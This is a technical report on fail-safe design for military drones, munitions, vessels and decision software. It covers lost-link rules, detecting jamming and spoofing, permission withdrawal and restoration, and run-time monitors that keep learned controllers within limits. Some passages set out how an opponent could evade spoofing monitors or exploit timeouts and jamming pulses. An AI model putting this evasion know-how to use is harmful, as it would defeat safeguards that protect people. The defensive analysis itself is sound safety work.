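Returning home saves the vehicle and its recorded data, but it requires a correct position, a safe route, enough energy and a home that can receive the vehicle. PX4 can start a return when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get back, and it does not cancel that return if the estimate later improves. Without a valid home or position estimate, this protection never triggers, and the user gets no warning. The drone then has only a battery-level check, which does not account for distance.

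A drone that flies straight home shows an opponent the direction of its crew. An opponent who tracks part of the flight can extend its path towards the launch site, and the paths of two drones returning from different directions cross there. Crews can reduce this risk by sending drones to a separate recovery site along an indirect route, but the detour uses battery power and someone has to collect the drones.

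The stored home point may be wrong. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) searched online discussions and named the return-home setting as the most common cause of runaway drones. Impatient users took off before the drone had saved its new home point, so it headed for an old one, sometimes several states away. Online complaints are a poor basis for ranking causes, but the mechanism is simple and can occur without enemy interference.

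Spoofing can send a returning drone to the wrong place in two ways. If it begins before take-off, the drone may store the wrong home point. The crew can catch this by comparing the stored point with a surveyed position. If spoofing begins in flight, the home point is correct but the drone miscalculates its own position. A drone that places itself three kilometres too far east will end its return three kilometres west of home, and checking the home point will not reveal the error.

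A drone can use a camera to find its way back without satellite navigation. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2018), a drone records what it sees on the way out and matches its view against that record on the way back. If data arrive too late, its safety monitor gives control to a human pilot. That is reasonable when only satellite navigation has failed, but if jamming has also cut the control link, the pilot cannot fly the drone.

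Civil lost-link procedures are meant to be predictable. According to Unmanned Airspace, DO-400, a document on such procedures, was written so that a drone's behaviour would make sense to other pilots and to controllers. Predictability also helps an opponent. Military planners can change the lost-link routes between sorties and give each day's routes to friendly units, but a unit that misses the update may shoot at a drone it does not expect.

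### Landing, disarming and self-neutralising

Landing takes the drone out of everyone else's airspace. The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023) compares small drones, some of which land and disarm when they lose communications. Landing is sensible over an empty field, but behind enemy lines it lets the opponent capture the drone. For a vessel, the nearest equivalent is to anchor, which requires shallow enough water and a place clear of traffic.

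The word "disarm" can cause an accident because it has two meanings. In PX4, disarming a drone stops its motors immediately. To a weapons engineer, disarming a munition means making its warhead unable to detonate. If one team writes "disarm on lost link" and another implements it, an aircraft may fall with a live warhead. A specification should name the part and its new state, such as "motors off" or "warhead safe".

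Making the warhead safe is a sound default for a weapon returning to base. But if the weapon is defending people, this removes their protection, and an opponent can still recover the explosive.

Self-neutralising means permanently disabling the warhead, erasing secret data or destroying the vehicle. It suits a munition that cannot land. Erasing data harms nobody nearby, but if the system erases its encryption keys too early, it may never be able to reconnect. Destroying the vehicle in the air scatters debris. The first edition of *STANAG 4671*, NATO's airworthiness code for drones, did not accept explosive destruction in flight as a means of emergency recovery. It also required protection against interference that could accidentally trigger the emergency function. Later editions have replaced it, and it was written for aircraft, not munitions, but both concerns apply to any system that can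 destroy itself.

### When two things fail together

Jamming often takes away the control link and satellite navigation at once, so the system needs a rule for combined failures as well as one for each failure. PX4 ranks its responses by severity and takes the more severe when two apply. If one failure calls for a return and another for a landing, the drone lands. This ranking reflects civil flight safety. Landing may be the worse choice over enemy territory, and a designer who keeps the built-in order has chosen it without considering that risk.

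*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) bases a drone's response on what it can still do. The drone hovers during a temporary loss of external services and returns to base if it has permanently lost communication but can still navigate. If it has lost navigation but can still control its path, it makes an emergency landing. If it cannot land safely, it stops its engines and opens a parachute.

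*DesCert* (2022), a study of drone software designed for certification, gives exact times for responding to a lost link or lost GPS. After three seconds without a heartbeat, the regular message that shows the link is working, the drone flies to a rally point and tries to reconnect for five seconds. If that fails, it returns to its launch point. After three seconds without GPS, it holds for five seconds, then uses its inertial sensors to reach the last waypoint it completed, lands there and reports its location. The reasoning is that the drone had a GPS signal at that waypoint, so it is more likely to get one there than at the rally point.

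In a war, the last waypoint may be in enemy territory, and the report may help the enemy find the drone. The two rules also conflict when a drone has lost both services, because each sends it to a different place. The designers need to list the possible combinations of conditions and choose a response to each. Three yes-or-no questions (is the link working, is the position reliable, and is there enough energy to return?) give eight combinations.

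### How long to wait

The timeout sets how long the system waits before it leaves its first lost-link state. A shorter timeout reduces the time the drone flies without operator control but causes more needless returns. As an illustration, suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second and has ten separate outages per sortie. Their lengths follow an exponential distribution averaging 20 seconds, so short outages are common and longer ones are steadily rarer.

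The chance that one outage lasts longer than T seconds is e^(−T/20). The chance of at least one needless return in ten outages is therefore 1 − (1 − e^(−T/20))^10.

| Timeout | Chance of at least one needless return per sortie | Distance flown before the drone reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 92% | 0.75 km |
| 60 seconds | 40% | 1.5 km |
| 90 seconds | 11% | 2.25 km |
| 120 seconds | 2.5% | 3 km |

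Doubling the timeout from 60 to 120 seconds cuts needless returns by a factor of about 16 but lets the drone fly twice as far, three kilometres, before it turns back. If it is heading away from home, the return is also three kilometres longer, so the wait and the extra return flight together use four minutes of battery. A drone that circles while it waits avoids the longer return but still uses two minutes of battery.

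This calculation fails under deliberate jamming because the opponent chooses how long the outage lasts. Under the exponential model, a drone that has already waited a minute can still expect the link back in another 20 seconds on average, which would be a bad assumption near a jammer. If 99 outages in 100 are ordinary and one is caused by a jammer that stays on for the rest of the sortie, the chance that jamming is the cause rises from 1% to 17% after 60 seconds of silence and to 80% after 120 seconds, when waiting longer is unlikely to help.

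The ten outages are also no longer independent, since one transmitter can cause them all. An opponent who learns the timeout can force a return by jamming for slightly longer, or keep the drone from doing useful work with slightly shorter interruptions. *DesCert* guards against an intermittent link with a rule that sends the drone home after three strikes. But if every three-second gap counted as a strike, ordinary outages in this example would end almost every sortie early. A limit on total time without contact over the last few minutes would be harder to trigger by accident.

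Airworthiness codes offer little help with deliberate interference. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, NATO's code does not cover wilful interference with the control link. DASA, Australia's defence aviation safety regulator, sets no design requirements for it either, although it expects organisations that design or buy drones to deal with it robustly. A drone can therefore meet the code even if nobody has checked its lost-link timeout against deliberate interference.

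### When the information is old

Decision-support software does not control a vehicle, so it cannot respond to lost contact by returning to base. When a feed stops, its map can look the same as it did a minute earlier, and it may keep making recommendations. The Pentagon's guidebook on testing autonomous systems does not cover decision aids that do not physically act, so designers need another method for finding these failures.

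*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers a five-step framework. Analysts draw the activities of the humans and the machine in separate lanes, then mark each point where information crosses between them. At each crossing they apply a general list of failure modes, adapted to the system. Finally, they trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

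The framework uses sets of questions called lenses. One lens, on machine behaviour, covers accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness (how well performance holds up outside the conditions the designers planned for). Another, on human intent, covers whether people use the output as the designers meant, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it.

The example is an invented air traffic system that recommends a new landing order when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. If the recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand, a busy controller may start ignoring the system or accept its advice without understanding it. The example illustrates the method but does not test whether it finds more problems than another method would.

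Suppose that headquarters software recommends which artillery battery should fire at which vehicle, and the drone watching one vehicle loses its link. At 40 km/h, the vehicle could be up to 670 metres away after one minute and 6.7 km away after ten. The area it could be in grows with the square of the time, from about 1.4 square kilometres after one minute to 140 after ten. Analysts applying the uncertainty question would ask whether the display shows this growth. Analysts applying the human intent lens would ask whether staff might fire at the old position because the symbol still looks current.

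Larwood and colleagues mention time-dependency as a lens that others could develop. For stale feeds, designers can already add their own question about how old each item can be before it stops supporting the recommendation. If an attack needs a vehicle's position to within 200 metres and the vehicle can travel at 40 km/h, its last known position is too old to use after 18 seconds. A bridge's position may stay valid for months, although a report that the bridge is intact may not.

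Software should measure a report's age from when the observation was made, since a delayed message can already be old when it arrives. This also requires a trustworthy clock, which the software may lose if satellite time is attacked. Software should handle missing reports as carefully as old ones. If a friendly unit's radio fails, its symbol should not simply disappear from the map, because staff may assume that nobody is there.

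### The table for five systems

The entries below are illustrative starting points, and analysis of a particular system and mission may change any of them. If contact returns and passes the recovery rule, the system can leave any state that has not permanently disabled it.

| System and state | Movement | Sensing and transmission | Targets and weapons | Next transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Surveillance drone:** waiting | Circle at a planned point | Cameras on, brief status messages | Keep tracks, store nominations | Timeout or low energy: return |
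| Returning | Take an indirect route to a recovery site | Cameras on, radio mostly silent | Save tracks with their ages | Position unreliable: navigate by camera |
| Navigating by camera | Match the outward route | Ignore satellite position | Make no new nominations | No match: land in the safest open area within reach |
| **Loitering munition:** waiting | Circle inside the assigned area | Cameras on, listen for orders | Start no new attacks | Timeout, low energy or unreliable position: withdraw |
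| Withdrawing | Go to a disposal area by the best remaining navigation | Cameras on, radio mostly silent | Warhead safe | Arrival, or too little energy to arrive: neutralise |
| Neutralising | Come down away from people | Erase secret data | Permanently disable the warhead | None |
| **Defensive interceptor:** network lost | Launcher stays in place | Local radar on | Track and nominate; local crew approves each launch | Crew also out of contact: restricted defence |
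| Restricted defence | Launcher stays in place | Local radar on | Launch only under authority given in advance | Radar unreliable: hold fire |
| Holding fire | Launcher stays in place | Sound a local alarm | No launches | Crew takes over |
| **Uncrewed vessel:** waiting | Slow down and keep clear of traffic | Collision-avoidance sensors on | Weapons locked | Timeout: withdraw |
| Withdrawing | Go to a planned area outside shipping lanes | Collision-avoidance sensors on, brief status messages | Weapons locked | Arrival or unreliable position: stay clear |
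| Staying clear | Anchor if the depth and traffic allow, otherwise keep away from shore and ships | Use radar and depth soundings | Weapons locked | Recovery crew arrives |
| **Decision-support software:** feed late | None | Show the age of each item | Mark affected recommendations | Item expires: stop using it |
| Feed expired | None | Show where the object could now be | Make no nominations from that item | Feeds conflict or clock unreliable: manual working |
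| Manual working | None | Keep the last confirmed picture, marked as old | Make no recommendations | Staff confirm a new picture |

The surveillance drone is the easiest case because it carries no weapon and is mainly valuable if it returns. Its landing rule still depends on the mission. If having the drone captured would be worse than losing it, the designers may choose to land it in a lake rather than a field.

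A loitering munition that loses contact needs a disposal area because returning to its crew with a warhead may be more dangerous than losing it. Planners have to choose that area before launch and keep people out of it, which may be impossible in a town. A munition already diving at a target needs a separate rule because continuing and turning away could both cause harm.

For the interceptor, losing contact with the wider network is different from losing contact with the crew beside the launcher. Treating both as "link lost" would either prevent a crew that can still make decisions from firing or let the launcher fire without a crew. An interceptor already in flight needs a separate rule, because it will come down somewhere if it loses guidance.

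The vessel can wait for days, so it rarely has to decide quickly because energy is running low. Its hazards come from surrounding traffic, including other vessels in its group. If the group loses a shared network, all its vessels will head for their waiting areas at the same time. Each therefore needs a separate area with enough room to drift without hitting another vessel.

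## Detecting degradation, withdrawing permissions and restoring them

The lost-link tables rely on conditions such as "position unreliable" and "contact returns". A system that cannot reach its operator has to assess these conditions itself, from readings that an opponent may be influencing. A check can miss a real problem, or it can raise a false alarm that leads the system to disable a function it needs. More sensitive checks usually miss fewer problems but raise more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

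### Checking messages

The simplest check is for missed heartbeats. In *DesCert*, for example, a drone acts after three seconds without one. Suppose heartbeats arrive every second and ordinary radio conditions lose one in ten at random. Three in a row will go missing about three times an hour without enemy interference, and five in a row about once every 31 hours. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so designers need to measure them on their own radios.

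A heartbeat shows only that one small message got through, not that the link can carry video or works in both directions. An opponent may also record a genuine message and replay it later. Software can catch this by checking each message's time stamp and sequence number. The sequence number reveals gaps and repeats even when the clock is wrong.

Authentication shows who sent a message, but many drones lack it. According to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026), the two main open-source autopilots use a message format, MAVLink, whose first version has no authentication. Anyone who can transmit on the right frequency can therefore inject commands. Version 2 offers optional signing with a secret key that every device on the network shares. An opponent who extracts the key from one captured drone could therefore sign orders to the others.

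A signed order can still be harmful. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an autopilot from a US defence research project that accepted only authenticated, correctly formed commands but remained vulnerable to any harmful command that was well formed, such as one from a captured control station. Software should discard forged messages without treating them as a lost link, or an opponent could disable the system by sending them.

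### Checking satellite signals

Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, has offered civilian users authenticated navigation data since July 2025, according to the EU space agency's page *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. Each satellite broadcasts its data with an authentication code and releases the key to that code later. An opponent therefore learns the key too late to forge data with it, provided that the receiver knows the correct time.

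Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, found a weakness in that last condition. The receiver checks that its own clock agrees with the time in the signal, but both can be wrong. In their experiments, false signals passed authentication on all four receivers, two of which were commercial products. The result applies where an opponent can influence both the receiver's clock and the signals it receives, so designers should protect the clock and set it from a separate source.

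EUSPA's *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* acknowledges that the service makes spoofing harder but does not prevent spoofing or jamming. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts the service to uses that do not affect human safety, unless certified or legally approved systems complement it. A weapon's permission to fire should therefore not depend on the service alone.

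Receivers can also look for signs of interference in the signal itself. Satellite signals are normally weaker than the receiver's background noise, so its automatic gain control, which adjusts amplification, mostly responds to the noise. Strong interference makes the receiver rapidly turn the gain down. Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, warn that gain readings on phones vary between devices and are hard to interpret. They also describe a 2017 conference where somebody left a signal simulator running. Many phones within about ten metres locked on to it and showed the wrong date or time.

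Another test compares the strengths of signals from different satellites. As an aircraft turns, each signal should strengthen or fade depending on the satellite's position in the sky, whereas false signals from one transmitter all arrive from the same direction and so strengthen or fade together. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* uses this difference in a test that needs no special antenna and works even when the calculated position looks normal. Signal-quality checks are good at exposing crude interference, but an opponent who matches the expected strengths or uses several transmitters is harder to detect.

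### Comparing satellite and inertial navigation

The navigation software compares the satellite position with the position predicted from inertial sensors. This comparison exposes a sudden jump of three kilometres but may miss a slow drift, because inertial sensors drift too and the software keeps correcting them with satellite data. The study of variable antenna orientations notes that false positions can corrupt an aircraft's inertial reference, after which the two sources no longer provide independent evidence.

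Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, measured how slowly a spoofed position must drift to go undetected. They simulated drones running a widely used autopilot and built a monitor to detect persistent disagreement between satellite-derived positions and the autopilot's predictions.

| Speed of the false drift | Flights in which the monitor raised an alarm | Error after one hour at that speed |
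|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 of 10 | None |
| 0.25 cm per second | 1 of 10 | 9 m |
| 0.5 cm per second | 1 of 10 | 18 m |
| 1 cm per second | 10 of 10 | 36 m |
| 2 to 20 cm per second | 20 of 20 at each of four speeds | 72 to 720 m |

At the two slowest speeds, the monitor raised alarms no more often than it did without an attack, so those results are no evidence that it detected the attack. The false-alarm rate is uncertain, because one alarm in ten flights is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

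An error that grows by 18 metres an hour hardly matters on a 20-minute drone flight, but over a vessel's week at sea it would reach three kilometres if nothing else corrected it. The researchers also added the monitor themselves and ran it on recorded data. The autopilot's built-in alarms stayed silent in all 20 simulated flights of an eight-drone swarm, even though false signals moved the drones about ten metres.

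In another simulation, the built-in alarm did go off when the spoofing stopped abruptly, because the return to the true position looked like a sudden jump. A system that relied on this alarm would keep its permissions throughout the spoofing and lose them when the genuine signal returned.

### Comparing sensors with each other

Drones in a group can check their satellite positions against the distances between them, which they measure by radio. This exposes a single drone with a false position, but if an opponent shifts every drone's satellite position by the same amount, the distances still match. Park and Yoo reproduced a published detector of this kind, and it flagged only one of 60 attacked flights (1.7%), which was below the 5% false-alarm rate they had set.

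Real spoofing transmitters seldom shift every drone's apparent position by exactly the same amount, so a detector can look for the small differences. In simulations in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026), the evidence of spoofing was about 123 times as strong for a 300-metre swarm as for a 90-metre one, and it weakened with the square of the transmitter's distance. The test is therefore of little use to a compact swarm far from the transmitter.

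A better check uses a reference outside the group, such as a camera that recognises landmarks at known positions. The reference may drift too, and Park and Yoo calculated how much this helps the opponent. Suppose the reference drifts at up to γ centimetres per second during a flight of length T. To avoid false alarms, the detector has to tolerate a disagreement of γT. An opponent who starts at time s and pushes the position at speed v, in the same direction as the drift, creates a disagreement of v(T − s) − γT by the end. The detector responds only if this exceeds γT, which requires

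v > 2γ / (1 − s/T).

For an attack that starts a quarter of the way through the flight, the slowest steady push that can be detected is about 2.7γ, where γ is the speed at which the reference drifts. The simulations gave 2.66γ plus 1.3 centimetres per second for noise, so if the reference drifted at one centimetre per second, a steady push slower than about four centimetres per second would go undetected. This limit does not cover attacks that start gently and accelerate, one of which took 33 seconds to detect instead of six. A simulated camera was accurate to about six centimetres while its landmarks were in view, but its error rose sharply once the drone had drifted more than about four metres.

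An outside reference can also help the drones recover their true positions, whereas an alarm alone would only warn them not to trust the satellites. When four of the eight drones had such a reference, the other four could combine it with their measured distances to locate themselves to within about 0.4 metres.

### Testing for unfamiliar images

Developers add a novelty test to detect objects that a camera's recognition model was never trained to recognise, because navigation checks cannot detect them. The model turns each image into a list of numbers that summarises its features, and the test measures how far that list is from the lists for the training images. Other tests compare the outputs of several models, on the theory that the outputs will differ for unfamiliar objects.

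Developers have to choose how much difference to allow before the test flags a frame. If the test wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames and the camera takes ten frames a second, the test will raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Waiting for several flagged frames in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and tend to produce the same error.

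Novelty tests are most useful against accidental problems such as fog, snow or a damaged lens. A good decoy passes them because it looks like the real target, which is well represented in the training data. A second kind of sensor may help. For example, a wooden copy of a tank may look right to an ordinary camera but have no engine heat for an infrared camera to detect. An opponent can add a heater, but then has to deceive two sensors in different ways.

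### Oktenli's proposal for permissions

Detecting degradation is useful only if it changes what the system may do. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, proposed a way to link detection to permissions in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. His proposal is not US policy, but he argues that it is compatible with existing policy.

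Oktenli's article is about a weapon's permission state, the set of actions its software may take at a given moment without new human input. In one example, a loitering munition loses its datalink and reliable satellite navigation while smoke and decoys obscure its view. The munition correctly reduces its permissions, but then it receives a clean position update or the link briefly returns. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, that one signal may restore full permission to attack.

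To prevent this, designers would first define the evidence each kind of action needs. Navigation might need only a reliable position. An attack might also need a recent identification of the target, agreement between sensors, and confirmation that the weapon is inside its permitted area and clear of protected sites. Lawyers and commanders would review these requirements before anyone fields the weapon.

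If a mandatory piece of evidence fails, the system immediately withdraws every permission that depends on it. It restores them slowly, after the evidence has stayed good for long enough, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has provided new input. Oktenli does not propose one waiting time for all weapons, because a short-range defensive system under mass attack needs a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians.

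The restored permission depends on the evidence used to grant it, so it lapses if the target track, navigation solution or software version changes before the weapon acts. Suppose a munition regains permission to attack a truck, then loses sight of it behind a building. The permission should not carry over to a truck that emerges on the other side, because that may be a different truck. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) makes a similar argument about software agents, which may act on an approval after the reasons for it no longer hold. It proposes establishing the authority again at the moment of action and refusing to act if that is impossible.

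Oktenli also wants red teams to attack the recovery step. They would plot the weapon's permissions throughout an attack to see whether it loses them at the stated point, whether it regains them too early, and whether pulses of interference can make it lose and regain them repeatedly. A test that only checks whether jamming fools the target classifier would miss these failures.

A weapon that is not permitted to attack can still navigate, observe, keep a track or relay data. This is part of Oktenli's answer to the objection that jamming would create a sanctuary for the enemy. In another article for the Modern War Institute, he limits the outcomes to four (act, hand the decision to a human, hold or abort) and argues for enforcing permissions outside the AI model.

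Oktenli's evidence is much weaker than his argument. *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026) reports 250 runs of a related design in a browser simulation. The software detected a collapse of trust in its sensors in under 200 milliseconds, measured on a simulated clock rather than real hardware. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, an abstract Oktenli wrote for the US defence research agency DARPA, gives an unsafe-action rate of 3.4%, compared with 42.3% for a design with a simple on-off threshold.

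The abstract proposes physical tests that had not yet been run, and defines an unsafe action in them as a command that exceeds the speed or turning limit for the current permission level. If the simulations used the same definition, that definition favours a design built to enforce those levels. Oktenli has provisional patents on the designs. The lowest permission level switches off the motors, which may suit the small ground rover he proposes to test but not an aircraft.

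These designs also reduce the evidence to a single trust score, whereas the article lists separate evidence for each action. The list seems safer for weapons because a single score lets excellent navigation offset doubt about the target, even though knowing where the weapon is does not help to identify the target. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), which concerns AI agents, argues for explicit rules on how evidence changes what an agent may do, and treats a learned component's judgement as evidence rather than permission.

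### Preventing rapid switching

A system with a single threshold for granting and withdrawing a permission can switch back and forth when a reading stays close to that threshold. Suppose a drone is allowed to nominate targets whenever its estimated position error is below 50 metres. If the estimate varies between 48 and 52 metres, the drone may gain and lose the permission every few seconds. Oktenli calls this "permission flapping". It can confuse operators, and an attack may begin during one of the brief intervals when the software allows it.

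Engineers can stop a permission from repeatedly switching on and off by using hysteresis, which means setting different thresholds for withdrawing and restoring it. A thermostat, for example, might start the heating at 19°C and stop it at 21°C, so that small changes around 20°C have no effect. Similarly, a drone could lose a permission when its position error reaches 50 metres and regain it only when the error falls below 20 metres. Designers can also require the error to stay below 20 metres for a set time.

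The drawback is that operators can no longer tell from the current readings what the system may do. At an error of 35 metres, the drone has the permission if its navigation has been good throughout the flight, but not if it is recovering from interference. The control screen therefore needs to show whether the drone has the permission, as well as the readings.

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that withdraws an AI agent's permissions quickly and restores them slowly, using 100 simulated records of an agent's condition. The rule lowered the agent's permission level whenever a combined score fell sharply, and raised it by one level after three good readings in a row. It responded to a sudden failure immediately, while a comparison rule that waited for three bad readings responded two intervals later. Raising the required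 number of good readings from two to four increased the average recovery time from 9.5 to 11.7 intervals.

When the researchers spread the same decline over 5 to 20 intervals, the quick rule almost never responded. The agent kept more permission than its score justified for 16 to 19 of the 20 intervals, compared with about 10 under the slower rule. The quick rule detected only sudden drops, and no single drop was large enough to trigger it. Slow spoofing could exploit the same weakness. Shihab and colleagues suggest also withdrawing permission when the score falls below a fixed level, but they have not tested this.

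The study's results also show the problem with combined scores. Trust was one of the three parts of the score, and the study's benchmark for low trust was anything below 0.60. On average, more than half of the increases in permission after recovery came while trust was still below that level.

### How many good readings are enough

In an illustrative example, a system checks its link once a second, and during interference each check falsely reads "good" with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If one good reading restores permission, the system avoids a wrong restoration over 30 seconds only when all 30 checks read "bad". The probability of this is 0.8^30, or about 0.1%, so the system wrongly restores permission about 99.9% of the time.

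If the system requires five good readings in a row, the chance that any particular five are all falsely good is 0.2^5, or 0.00032. A run of five can start at the first check, or at any of the next 25 if the preceding reading was bad. The chance of a wrong restoration within 30 seconds is therefore about 0.00032 × (1 + 25 × 0.8), or 0.7%.

Requiring five "good" checks in a row lengthens the wait when the link is sound. If each check reads "good" 95% of the time, the average wait is (1 − 0.95^5) / (0.05 × 0.95^5), or about six seconds at one check per second.

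| Good readings required in a row | Chance of wrong restoration in 30 seconds of interference | Average wait on a sound link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1.1 seconds |
| 2 | 64% | 2.2 seconds |
| 3 | 17% | 3.3 seconds |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5.8 seconds |
| 8 | 0.005% | 10.1 seconds |

The figures in both columns depend on the conditions. Over an hour of interference, the chance that five "good" readings in a row will wrongly restore permission rises to about 60%, and the system would need eight in a row to bring it back to 0.7%. A weak but usable link that reads "good" only half the time would take about a minute, on average, to produce five in a row. Designers therefore need to know how long interference may last and how good an ordinary link is before they choose how many readings to require.

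### Why repeated readings need independent confirmation

The calculation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if one false reading does not make the next more likely. Interference often changes slowly, so this assumption can fail even without a clever opponent. Suppose false "good" readings still make up 20% of the total, but each has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The chance of a wrong restoration within 30 seconds then rises from 0.7% to about 40%.

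An opponent can make the readings fully dependent on one another. If a jammer repeatedly runs for 24 seconds and pauses for six, 20% of the readings are still good, but they all fall within the pauses, so the system restores permission in every pause. Those readings are accurate because the link is working, but it will fail again before the operator can rely on it to stop an attack. A successful spoofer may make every reading look good for as long as the deception lasts, in which case no number of readings from the same source is enough to justify restoring permission.

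If restoring permission also requires confirmation from an independent source, the opponent must deceive that source too. Suppose the jammer cannot affect this second source, but it wrongly supports restoration 10% of the time. Each pause in the jamming then has a 10% chance of wrongly restoring permission, rather than always doing so. Over ten pauses, however, the probability of at least one wrong restoration is 65%. The system should therefore record failures and either wait longer after each one or require an operator's approval after several.

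Two sensors are independent only if the same attack or fault is unlikely to affect both. Two satellite receivers on one drone are a poor check on each other, as are two recognition models trained on the same images. In Park and Yoo's simulations, a detector caught every attack when its outside references failed separately, but only 17% of attacks when the references had a 10% rate of failing together.

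An illustrative set of rules for an armed drone might look like this.

| Permission | Withdraw it when | Restore it when |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate by satellite | Satellite position disagrees with inertial sensors or landmarks, suddenly or by a slowly growing amount | Landmarks at several separate places match the satellite position |
| Accept new orders | Recent authenticated messages stop arriving | Authenticated messages pass in both directions for a set time |
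| Nominate targets | The track breaks, its age exceeds the limit or the image is unfamiliar | The model identifies the object again in new images and a different kind of sensor agrees |
| Start an attack | Any evidence the attack requires fails | All that evidence is good again and an operator approves this target |

Under the first row, satellite navigation may stay off for the rest of a flight over the sea, where there are no landmarks. This is consistent with the advice to airline crews to distrust GPS after a spoofing episode. The drone can still use its inertial sensors to head for a recovery area.

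Slow recovery is harder to accept in a defensive weapon. If a missile will arrive in 20 seconds, a six-second wait uses almost a third of the time available to stop it. If a crew sits beside the launcher, designers can let the crew restore permission sooner, after checking the radar picture themselves. This helps only if the crew has information that the attack has not corrupted, which the Patriot crews in Iraq largely lacked.

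## Keeping a learned controller within limits without an operator

Withdrawing a permission prevents one type of action but does not make the remaining actions safe. A drone that has lost permission to attack still has to fly, and if a neural network is flying it, the network may steer it into a hill or across a border. No operator can correct the mistake while the link is down.

Engineers train a learned controller on examples or simulated trials instead of writing its rules by hand, so they often cannot predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Testing alone cannot show that the controller is safe enough, because it would take too long. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. Showing by flight testing that a controller meets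 this standard would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft. A military buyer who accepted one failure in 100,000 hours would still need 34 years of continuous flying, and would have to start again whenever the developers retrained the network.

Run-time assurance avoids this problem by verifying a small, simple monitor instead of the learned controller. The monitor checks the controller's commands and overrides any that would break a safety limit.

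### How the monitor decides

Many times a second, the learned controller proposes a command and the monitor calculates where the vehicle would be one step after following it. From that point, the monitor simulates a backup manoeuvre that engineers chose in advance, such as a level turn away from a boundary. If the simulated manoeuvre stays within every limit and ends in a condition the vehicle can maintain, such as circling in clear air, the monitor passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise the vehicle carries out the backup manoeuvre, which it still has room to do because the monitor confirmed this before letting the previous command through.

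The monitor has to look ahead because a vehicle can be within its limits but already unable to avoid exceeding them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

Simulating the backup during the mission suits complicated vehicles, although the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. For a simple vehicle, engineers can calculate all the safe combinations of position and speed beforehand. For example, a multirotor drone flying at 25 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 25² / (2 × 5) = 62.5 metres to stop. If it is heading towards a geofence, a boundary that exists only as coordinates in its software, the monitor must start braking at least that far away.

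Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and others on safely upgrading control software while it runs. In 2001 Sha applied the idea to aircraft and described it as using "simplicity to control complexity". Developers can retrain the learned controller without repeating the safety proof, because the proof depends only on the monitor, the switch and the backup. They still need some confidence in the controller, because if it keeps running into its limits, the system will spend the mission carrying out backup manoeuvres.

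### The barrier condition

A Simplex monitor either accepts a command or replaces it, so the vehicle's movements can change abruptly. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It accepts any command u that satisfies

∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The table explains each symbol, using a multirotor that flies straight towards a geofence and whose command sets its speed directly.

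| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | The vehicle's state | The drone's position |
| u | The command | Speed towards the fence |
| h(x) | The safety margin, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge | Distance to the fence |
| ∇h(x) | How the margin changes when the state changes | It falls by one metre for each metre flown |
| f(x) | How the state changes whatever the command | Zero in still air |
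| g(x) | How strongly the command changes the state | One, because the drone flies at the speed commanded |
| α | A rising function, zero at zero, that sets how fast the margin may shrink | 0.2 × the distance |

The first part of the formula is the rate at which the margin grows or shrinks. In the example, the condition becomes −u + 0.2h ≥ 0, so the drone's speed in metres per second may not exceed a fifth of its distance from the fence in metres. It may fly at up to 25 metres per second when it is 125 metres away, and at up to one when it is five metres away. If the learned controller commands 20 metres per second at a distance of 50 metres, the filter reduces the speed to 10, the closest value that meets the condition.

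This filter begins to slow the drone at 125 metres, twice the distance at which a Simplex monitor would have to brake. The drone flies more smoothly but loses some of the area it could have used. Designers also have to choose an α that suits the drone's braking ability. With an α of 0.2, the drone must brake at up to 0.2 × 25 = 5 metres per second squared. A drone that could brake at only 3 metres per second squared would need an α of 0.12 and would have to start slowing about 208 metres from the fence.

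### What the aviation standard requires

The standards body ASTM first published a standard for run-time assurance in 2017. The current edition is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It gives manufacturers a way to use software that they cannot certify by traditional methods, and to update it after certification with less repeated work. One of its worked examples is ground-collision avoidance, which US fighters already have in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS).

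| Part in the standard | Task | Equivalent in Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Fly the mission | The human pilot |
| Input manager | Check data before the other parts use them | Tests for failed subsystems |
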